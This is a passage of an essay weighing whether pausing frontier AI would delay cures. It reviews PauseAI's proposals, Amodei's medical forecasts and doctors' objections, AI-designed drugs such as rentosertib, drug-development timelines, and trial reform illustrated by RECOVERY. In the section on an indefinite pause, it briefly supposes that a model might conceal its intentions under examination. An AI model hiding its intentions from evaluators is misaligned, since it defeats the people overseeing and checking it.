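Anthropic's first voluntary step is much shorter than either, a wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it almost laughably inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes,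 optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off, which would make the total delay 12 weeks. A delay that short would hardly affect patients, but researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in that time either.

### Wasted time, evasion and a pause that never ends

Developers might not use the extra time for safety. A law that only delays new models doesn't require anyone to study alignment, so a company could spend the months on products or on preparing its next training run. Less careful companies might evade the law. A pause that starts too early would also waste time if researchers need advanced models to experiment on, which is Amodei's complaint about 2023. PauseAI would therefore let an authority approve some training runs, so that researchers could study larger systems whose safety they can assure.

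PauseAI proposes monitoring hardware to stop developers from evading a pause. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and custom buildings, which are hard to hide. The group argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. It wants a treaty backed by economic sanctions and says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. It concedes that better algorithms are harder to police than chips, and developers who need less hardware are harder to detect. Even so, a secret project would probably be smaller and slower than the open race it replaced, so some evasion would weaken a pause but not make it useless.

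A long pause also creates a problem if chips keep improving. By PauseAI's figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far stronger models almost immediately, and that jump might be more dangerous than the gradual progress the pause interrupted. PauseAI proposes pausing the relevant hardware improvements too. This would prevent the jump, but it would broaden the slowdown and could hold back medical researchers, who use the same chips.

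PauseAI's conditions for ending a pause could also make it permanent. The group wants a pause until there is broad agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely, and elsewhere it sets the standard at "provably safe" AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would extend a temporary ban by default, because nobody currently knows how to prove that a new system is safe. A model might conceal its intentions even under close examination. Some people might also want to keep the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs. The essay cites Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 and eventually closed all its reactors.

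PauseAI acknowledges that if AI became taboo, people would never get its benefits and might face other existential risks without its help. It proposes to state in advance the conditions for resuming development, and to restrict only the largest general models. The restrictions would apply to models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ training operations, or capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4. Most medical diagnosis programs fall below all three limits, but by late 2026 the capability limit would cover practically any new general-purpose model.

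Stating the conditions in advance helps patients only if developers have a realistic chance of meeting them. A delayed cure would be much more likely to arrive if a regulator required strong evidence of safety from outside evaluators rather than proof. Some risk of catastrophe would remain, and supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much they would accept.

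## What AI has delivered in medicine so far, and what is promised

The argument against slowing AI starts from the premise that advanced AI will yield major cures. The best-known forecast is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*). This would include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei calls this "the compressed 21st century" (Angelo, 2026).

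EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the forecast depended on powerful AI appearing first, and that Amodei set different goals for different diseases. By powerful AI he meant systems smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. Anything that delayed such systems would therefore delay the cures. He expected deaths from cancer, or new cases of it, to fall by at least 95%, and he suspected that fairly simple treatments could eventually prevent Alzheimer's.

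Amodei's latest prediction is bolder. In a 42-minute video for prospective investors, released by Anthropic on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He did not make that prediction conditional on powerful AI, perhaps because he thinks it is nearly here, though he added that an "age of miracles" depends on doing this right. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders wrote more cautiously that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" a similar list of diseases.

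Cancer and cardiovascular disease together cause nearly half of the world's deaths, so if Amodei is right, even a fairly short delay could lead to a very large number of deaths.

Leaders of other AI companies have made similar forecasts. Hassabis said in 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within a decade or so. He has also suggested that AI could cut drug development from about ten years to months or even weeks (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects significant progress in treating diseases within 12 to 18 months and thinks AI could eventually make death a choice (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*).

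Altman was more tentative in September 2025, when he wrote that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power. The AI publication Transformer noted in August 2026 that the world's AI data centres already draw about 30 gigawatts and cancer has not been cured. This is a weak test of Altman's suggestion, because most of those data centres are used for other things.

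These forecasts are hard to check because "cure" can mean several things. The Argument asks whether curing cancer means that it never comes back, or that survivors live as long as people who never had it. A partial success would also support the case against slowing AI. A drug that kept people with advanced cancer alive for another 20 years would prevent many early deaths, even though it wouldn't eliminate the disease.

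### Lauterbach and the doctors

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, replied to Amodei on X. He accepted that using AI against these diseases could do some good, but said curing them within ten years was impossible. He added that he couldn't tell whether people like Amodei knew nothing about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026). Ignorance seems unlikely, since Amodei began his career as a biologist, but he may sincerely expect AI to become far more capable than Lauterbach does.

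Other doctors and drug developers gave more detailed reasons, many of which Marcus (2026) collected in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing if Amodei's prediction came true, but that this was unlikely. He said that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page", and that randomised trials in people are the slowest part of the work. He expects steady, incremental progress. Rich Law, another critic, said that scientists have data on less than 1% of biology. He thought AI would probably help to produce a few better drugs slightly faster.

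The other common objection is that clinical trials take a long time. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks a more realistic goal is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease people live with, like HIV.

Some of these critics are enthusiastic about AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who called the ten-year goal impossible, also said he was very optimistic about what AI will do for health. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a self-declared "superfan" of Hassabis. His enthusiasm makes his objection harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

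Ramesh reports that, according to Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, the company had tried out about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. This is good evidence against the idea that AI can already invent medicines by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up human chemists' work, which is what most drug companies use it for. Leiden was also disputing a different claim, the forecast that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years.

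Several critics objected to Amodei's motives. Melinda Chu, a doctor at Saint Louis University who researches medical AI, said that he was drumming up interest in the share sale and that Anthropic had given no sign it would contribute anything meaningful to these goals. Her second claim is a little overstated because, according to Ramesh, Anthropic has started its own drug programmes and works with six organisations that develop medicines. Most of this work has not reached human testing, however.

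Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that didn't work. But Holmes was convicted of deceiving investors about a product she claimed to have already, whereas Amodei is making a prediction and has publicly admitted how little AI has achieved so far. In August he wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). He said the best answer to the critics was to actually cure cancer.

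The critics make a strong case that nobody should plan on these four diseases disappearing by 2036, though even the steady progress Ricks expects would save some lives.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is probably the best example so far of a drug that AI helped create from the beginning. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Most patients die within several years of diagnosis.

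Insilico used AI to find a protein for a drug to target and to design molecules against it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes how the company analysed data on gene activity and chose an enzyme called TNIK. A generative system then proposed molecules that might block the enzyme. To block it, a molecule had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular spot on TNIK and have a water-repelling part that would fit into a deep pocket nearby, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

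*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development, which often takes several years. The drug then proved safe enough for further testing in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers.

A small phase 2 trial followed in China, with 71 patients. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Everyone could stay on their usual medicines. After 12 weeks, the researchers measured how much air the patients could force out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. It had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo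 group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

That difference is encouraging, because existing drugs for the disease mostly slow the decline and don't reverse it. But the trial was mainly a test of safety, and 18 patients are too few to measure the benefit precisely. The trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine* gave a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 186 millilitres for the change at 60 mg, and of −116 to 76 for placebo. These ranges overlap, so the real benefit could be much smaller than the difference between the averages. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether patients live longer. Some patients had side effects, including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

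The next trial should resolve some of these questions. Insilico announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the first patient had received the drug on 9 September, in what it calls the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, so in 2029 or 2030. AI would then have delivered a treatment for one fairly uncommon lung disease almost halfway through Amodei's decade.

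### Other drugs and how often they succeed

In August 2026, Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Companies have used computers to design drugs for decades, and there is no agreed point at which a drug counts as AI-discovered.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, shows why it is hard to say which drugs count as AI drugs. The biotech company Nimbus developed it with software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules behave. The Japanese drug company Takeda then bought the drug, and announced in December 2025 that it had beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials. Zasocitinib is further along than rentosertib, but much of the software relies on physics. If the drug is excluded for that reason, AI's record is thinner.

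AI has already helped to find a new use for an existing drug. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the Food and Drug Administration approved it for them in 2022. The process was quick partly because doctors already knew a lot about the drug's safety, which they wouldn't with a new molecule.

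People sometimes give AI too much credit for medical advances. In 2026, technology enthusiasts pointed to Moderna's cancer vaccine as proof that AI was discovering such vaccines. The publication Transformer called this a huge stretch. Moderna used machine learning, but the vaccine was in human trials before ChatGPT came out.

There have been prominent failures too. In 2023, a BenevolentAI cream for eczema did no better than placebo at relieving itching and inflammation in a phase 2 trial. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to search for drugs, tested REC-994, a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, in a phase 2 trial with 62 patients. After a year, brain scans hinted that the drug was working. The hints disappeared when Recursion followed the patients for longer, and it dropped the drug in May 2025. The same thing could happen to rentosertib.

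Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at the overall record in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They counted drugs and vaccines from companies that specialise in AI, including old drugs with new uses:

| Stage | Completed | Succeeded | Success rate | Usual rate for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | about 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | roughly similar |

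The difference between the phases makes sense because safety in phase 1 depends largely on the molecule's chemistry, while success in phase 2 also depends on having picked the right target. So AI may already be good at designing molecules, but choosing targets is about as hard as ever.

However, ten drugs are too few to be sure of this. With four successes out of ten, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that if these rates held and phase 3 trials went as they usually do, the share of drugs that pass all three phases would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. Nearly doubling the success rate would be a great achievement, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

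### What this record says about stronger AI

Drugs take so long to develop that the results now coming in reflect the AI of several years ago. Insilico designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, using systems built for drug discovery. Even if the AI models of 2026 were brilliant at medicine, none of the drugs they designed could have finished phase 3 by now. So the lack of approved drugs is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, and the few successes so far are weak evidence that general-purpose models will produce many cures.

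There are a few early signs of what newer models can do. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may work as a new way to edit genes. This discovery in basic biology could turn out to be important, but even important discoveries can take a long time to help anyone. Scientists showed how to use CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, in 2012, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

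How well the past record predicts future results depends on why so many drugs fail in phase 2. The reason may be that people, and the AI systems they have used so far, aren't clever enough to work out which targets matter. If so, much smarter AI might do far better, and the past success rate would be a poor guide.

The other possible explanation, which Transformer argues for, is that nobody has the necessary data. Cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and scientists usually have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they can't watch the same tumour cell change over time. Much of the existing data also lacks important details, or has them only in old lab notebooks that no AI can read. Hassabis's AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades building a clean database of them, but no such database exists for cancer. A superintelligence would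 have to wait for someone to collect the missing data, just as human researchers do.

People who expect more from superintelligence reply that it would design better experiments, need fewer of them and find patterns that people have missed in existing data. This seems partly plausible, since researchers waste a lot of time on badly chosen experiments. But nobody knows how much better the experiments could get, and some important questions would probably still require new measurements from living people. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer, but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

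The phase 2 success rate is probably the best early test of who is right. If newer AI systems model disease more accurately, drugs chosen with their help should start passing phase 2 more often, years before most of them could be approved. It would take about 50 completed trials to reliably tell a success rate of 60% from the current 40%. Until then, anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade is relying mainly on a forecast of AI's future capabilities, and very little on what it has done for patients.

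## How much of the wait for a cure AI can shorten

Even if AI can find the cures its developers promise, slowing AI development delays a treatment only when the lack of better AI is what holds that treatment up. For most of its development, a new drug is held up by something else. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) calls clinical trials the real bottleneck, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in emphasising what its models can do for science.

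### Time, cost and failure at each stage

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage takes, what it costs and how many drugs get through it. Trials often overlap, so the table counts the months from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug ($ million) | Share of drugs that move on |
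|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 66% |
| Regulator's review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88% |

The stages of drug development add up to nearly ten years, about seven of them after human trials begin. One in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches approval. An approved drug costs about $173 million in direct spending, including studies after approval. Including the cost of failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. Cancer drugs do worse than average. About 4% get from laboratory tests to approval, compared with 15.5% of drugs for infections, and their phase 3 trials last almost five years.

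Trials have not become faster since then. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which uses figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the idle time between trials had grown by three months.

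### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take eight. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), who runs the company that developed zasocitinib, says four years is realistic for discovery. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years, and the whole process falls from 12 years to 8.4. Making discovery instant would save less than five more months, because the eight years of trials and approval would remain.

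AI could also help with the trials, for instance by finding suitable patients sooner. OpenAI cites an estimate that such uses of AI could cut the time spent in trials by more than 20%. If trials take seven of the eight years, a 20% cut would save another 1.4 years, bringing the total to about seven. But a company can't replace the trials with an AI system's forecast of their results. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that even a very sophisticated prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

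The largest gain could come from drugs failing less often. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply that seven candidates fail in trials or review for every one that succeeds, and that a failure takes about three years on average. If a company could test only one candidate at a time, the seven failures would take 21 years. Doubling the success rate to one in four would leave three failures and save 12 years, three times as much as instant discovery would save.

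In practice, companies test many candidates at once. If eight companies each test an unrelated candidate, the chance that at least one works is 66% at the current success rate and 90% at the doubled rate. Either way, a drug that works still takes eight years. So a higher success rate saves the most time for diseases where researchers have to learn from one attempt before starting the next.

Improvement would help most in phase 2. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a model he and his colleagues built to compare equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates. Better success in trials, especially around phase 2, made the biggest difference. Newer figures suggest that AI hasn't yet improved phase 2 success. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies recently passed phase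 1, but that in phase 2 they did about as well as small companies' other drugs. The sample was fairly small. If every drug passed phase 1 at that 75% rate and nothing else changed, the share reaching approval would rise from 12.5% to about 16%.

### Waiting for AI or queuing for trials

When the steps toward a cure run in sequence, delaying AI by a year can delay the cure by a full year, even if AI removes only 30% of the wait. Suppose that nobody can find a certain drug without an AI model that arrives at the start of 2028. The model takes 0.4 years to find it, trials and approval take eight years, and patients get the drug in mid-2036. If the model arrives a year later, they get it in mid-2037, because trials can't begin until there is a drug to test.

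Patients lose slightly less if researchers can make progress without the new model. In a one-year delay, the researchers would do a quarter of the four years of discovery themselves, and the model would then finish the rest in 0.3 years. The drug would arrive 0.9 years late. More generally, if AI makes a step *s* times faster, a delay of *d* years in getting the AI costs

*d* × (1 − 1/*s*)

years, provided that people don't finish the step in the meantime. The loss can't exceed the time that AI would have saved, so even a permanent ban would delay this drug by only 3.6 years.

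The loss is much smaller when AI speeds up a step only a little. If AI would shorten a trial by 20%, *s* is 1.25, and a year without it sets back a drug already in trials by about ten weeks. Some of that loss might not happen, because companies could still recruit patients and clean up data with existing models if the slowdown left those in use.

Patients may also lose little from a delay in AI if trials are already full. For example, if hospitals and funders can start testing 100 drugs a year and 300 promising drugs are waiting, a drug that joins the queue at the start of 2028 begins trials in 2031. If AI is a year late and no other drugs join in the meantime, the drug joins at the start of 2029 with only 200 ahead of it, so it still begins trials in 2031. If other drugs do join, this one starts later, but another drug takes its place, so 100 drugs still enter trials each year.

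However, companies don't have to test drugs in the order they find them. If AI found a drug far better than the ones already waiting, its owner would probably move it to the front, and a year's delay to the AI would again make patients wait a year longer. A queue therefore protects patients from a slowdown only if AI would mostly have added more drugs of ordinary quality.

There is some evidence that promising drugs are already waiting in a queue. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* retells a story from Ben Liu, the head of Formation Bio, about offering a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company, which replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to pursue. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* adds that the number of drugs in development has doubled while American approvals have stayed at several dozen a year. Formation Bio has an interest in blaming trials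 for the delay, because its business is running them more efficiently.

Another possible explanation for the doubling is that companies are developing many similar drugs. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by the AI researcher Daphne Koller, cites an analysis of the drugs in development in 2024. In that analysis, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of drug-target pairings. Only about 30 new targets entered development that year, compared with around 100 per year before the pandemic. More trial capacity would not turn the tenth drug for a familiar target into a new cure. AI that found better targets might lead to new cures, and delaying it could then delay those cures, even though companies already have thousands of drugs to test.

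### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* already allows for many of these limits. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In biology, he thinks the main limits are slow experiments, a lack of clear data and the complexity of living things. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Trials also involve rules and paperwork, some of which he considers unnecessary.

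He still expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, because he imagines it doing the whole job of a biologist and not just analysing data. It would choose experiments, direct people or robots to carry them out, and invent new methods. Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He gives several reasons to think that cleverer researchers would make these discoveries faster:

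- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often start out small and neglected, so ideas seem to matter more than money.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many at once.

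Amodei finds a thousand years of progress in five to ten years conceivable, but doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years' worth in one, because working on more projects at once doesn't make any single experiment faster, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

This is a reasonable argument for faster discovery, though it relies on hindsight. Researchers in the 1990s would have had to pick CRISPR out from many other curiosities that led nowhere. Earlier discovery also wouldn't have shortened the 11-year wait for the first approved treatment.

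Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to separate its benefit from chance, whereas regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. He therefore thinks that a very effective drug could get through trials in about a year. The statistics partly support him, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But the Covid trials were also quick because the virus was spreading fast and people fell ill within days of catching it. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait until some of the people who didn't take it develop the disease.

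Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, makes a similar objection in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and about 84% of phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare enough that a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials. Better predictions didn't make these trials quick or cheap, although a drug that prevented nearly all fractures could probably be tested in a smaller one.

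If Amodei is right about both discovery and trials, a slowdown would postpone cures by almost its full length, because the five to ten years he forecasts begin only when powerful AI arrives. But his forecast also depends on companies testing many drugs at once, and he has doubts about that. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he predicted that AI would discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". If that happened, delaying AI by a year would postpone cures by less than a year, except for drugs good enough to go to the front of the queue.

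### Koller's reply

Koller founded insitro, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, and she expects AI to transform human health eventually. But Shaywitz reports that Koller, like Ricks, thinks scientists understand too little of human biology for a clever AI to find cures in what is already known. She also points out that AI improves fastest when it gets quick and accurate feedback, as it does in coding. In medicine, the most important feedback comes from trials that take years.

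The *Sources & Evidence* companion estimates how much time AI could save after a company has chosen its molecule. It divides the 108 months from that choice to the drug's launch into four parts:

- 54 months of treating patients and following them to see what happens
- 26 months of running the trials, such as opening sites, recruiting and cleaning data
- 16 months of regulatory review
- 12 months of final laboratory and animal work

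Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could remove 11–17% of the total, or roughly 12 to 18 months, almost none of it from the 54 months of treatment and follow-up. On this estimate, a one-year delay to AI would set back a drug already in development by six to nine weeks. Even a permanent ban would delay that drug by no more than 18 months, while on Amodei's forecast it would deprive patients of decades of medical progress. The two sides therefore disagree much more about a permanent ban than about a short slowdown.

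The estimate is the publication's own and depends on its assumptions. One is that the follow-up period is fixed, which Amodei disputes. His view is most plausible for diseases that progress quickly. If a new drug kept most people with pancreatic cancer alive for two years, doctors would notice long before a five-year trial ended.

The historical record favours Koller. *Six decades of evidence* finds that the share of drugs that fail in clinical trials has stayed between 80% and 91% since the 1960s, despite huge advances in genetics and chemistry. AI would have to lower the failure rate when those advances did not. But Deep Phenotype reports that AstraZeneca raised the share of its chosen molecules that completed phase 3 from 4% to 19% within about a decade, by checking more strictly that it had the right target, dose and patients. If better judgement can raise the success rate that much,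 AI might raise it further.

Ageing is the hardest case for Amodei, because a trial might have to follow people for decades to show that a drug extends their lives. If finding the drug requires AI, delaying AI by a year would still delay the drug by a year. But many people who are old today would die before the trial ended, even if nobody slowed AI down.

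## Trial and regulatory reform as a faster route to cures

If trials and approval take up most of the wait for a cure, people who want cures sooner could start by reforming them. Reform would also help with drugs that already exist, and changes such as quicker ethics review carry no risk of human extinction, which some people fear from AI. People who oppose slowing AI because they want to help patients may therefore be neglecting a larger cause of delay.

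Most of this case comes from Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project. She thinks a lack of intelligence rarely holds progress back, and points out that London is short of homes although builders have known how to build them for centuries. She doesn't argue for slowing AI, and she expects it to design better drugs. But she thinks that without reform those drugs will reach patients slowly, and companies won't develop some of them at all.

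Her evidence for the last point comes from cancer. Regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, in place of proof that patients live longer. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted one in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7–23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. But companies have an obvious reason to avoid long trials, which use up years of a drug's patent.

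### Starting human trials sooner

To get the FDA's permission for a first human trial, an American company submits its laboratory and animal results and explains how it makes the drug. An ethics committee separately reviews the trial plan. In Australia, most early trials need only the ethics committee's approval. The committee also checks the science, and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Teslo wants the United States to adopt this system for most conventional drugs but keep the FDA's review for riskier products such as new gene therapies. She says Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast as American ones, though her estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

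The US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, has published a plan to bring early trials back to the US. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) puts the Australian wait at less than 70 days from the final protocol to the start of the trial. The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days, so abolishing it would save a month. Most of the American delay comes before and after that review. Companies take an average of 380 days from asking for a preliminary meeting with the FDA to submitting their application. Afterwards, ethics review and contract negotiations with hospitals can add up to 13 months.

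Some of those 380 days go to tests that protect volunteers, but HHS thinks companies do a lot of unnecessary work because the FDA has never clearly said what it needs. For example, some companies collect more than six months of data on how long a drug stays stable, though they only have to show that it will stay stable for the length of the trial. The department estimates that clearer rules would save 6 to 12 months. If hospitals also eliminated the 13 months, which almost certainly won't happen, a drug would reach patients about two years sooner.

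American officials worry most about competition from China. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Chinese applicants must commit to starting a trial within 12 weeks of applying. China is faster partly because it lets researchers begin trials of new cell and gene therapies on their own initiative, which HHS acknowledges involves trade-offs in oversight and quality. Britain has also tried to catch up, and its government promised in 2025 to cut the setup time for commercial trials from about 250 days to 150.

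In June 2026, the FDA opened a website and a telephone line to explain its requirements for phase 1 trials. In September it launched a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives. HHS is also considering a rule that would let one ethics committee approve a trial at every participating hospital. At present, dozens of committees may separately review the same document.

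### RECOVERY

British researchers showed in 2020 how much time a simple trial can save. RECOVERY, which tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, enrolled its first patient nine days after the first meeting, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*. Its organisers wrote the protocol in two days by adapting one from a 1988 trial of heart attack treatments. The protocol was 22 pages long at first and later grew to 33. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, noted that this was less than a tenth as long as the protocol for an American trial of remdesivir, a Covid drug.

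Doctors could enrol almost any Covid patient in hospital unless they thought taking part would put the patient at substantial risk. A central computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. All the drugs shared one comparison group, which was twice as large as each drug group to make the comparisons more precise, and the organisers could add or drop drugs during the trial. Hospital staff filled in one online follow-up form per patient, and the researchers got much of the other information from routine health records. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which would be a serious flaw in a trial of pain relief but matters much less when the outcome is death.

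One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for other conditions since the 1950s. Nobody knew whether steroids helped against Covid. Many guidelines advised against them, but some hospitals gave them to as many as half of their patients. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported that RECOVERY recruited 11,303 people between 19 March and 8 June 2020 and assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group died, compared with 25.7% of the usual care group. Adjusted for age, the death rate was 17% lower with dexamethasone (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%).

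The benefit depended on how ill the patients were. In the table, a rate ratio below 1 means that dexamethasone reduced deaths.

| Breathing support at the start | Patients | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 1,007 | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 3,883 | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 1,535 | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

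Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators who took it, and about one for every 35 on oxygen. It didn't help patients who needed no breathing support, and may have harmed them.

A small trial would probably have missed much of this. The organisers calculated that they needed 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care to reliably detect a 20% fall in deaths. Six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, and the pooled evidence for a benefit depends heavily on RECOVERY.

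The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began. Martin Landray, who helped lead the trial, recalled in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that the lunchtime announcement "became policy by tea time". NHS England's *COVID treatment developed in the NHS saves a million lives* (2021) estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 people in the UK and about a million worldwide in nine months. The statistician Kevin McConway, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to estimate of lives saved in the UK and globally*, doubted such exact figures but was sure the drug had saved large numbers of people. BreakingNews.ie's *Dexamethasone finding may have already saved 650,000 lives* reported a separate study's estimate of 650,000 lives saved worldwide in the second half of 2020, and possibly up to 1.4 million.

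The drug was already in hospital pharmacies and doctors only lacked good evidence about whom to give it to, so saving these people did not require better AI. Other old drugs may have uses that nobody has properly tested, partly because a company earns little from proving that a cheap generic works.

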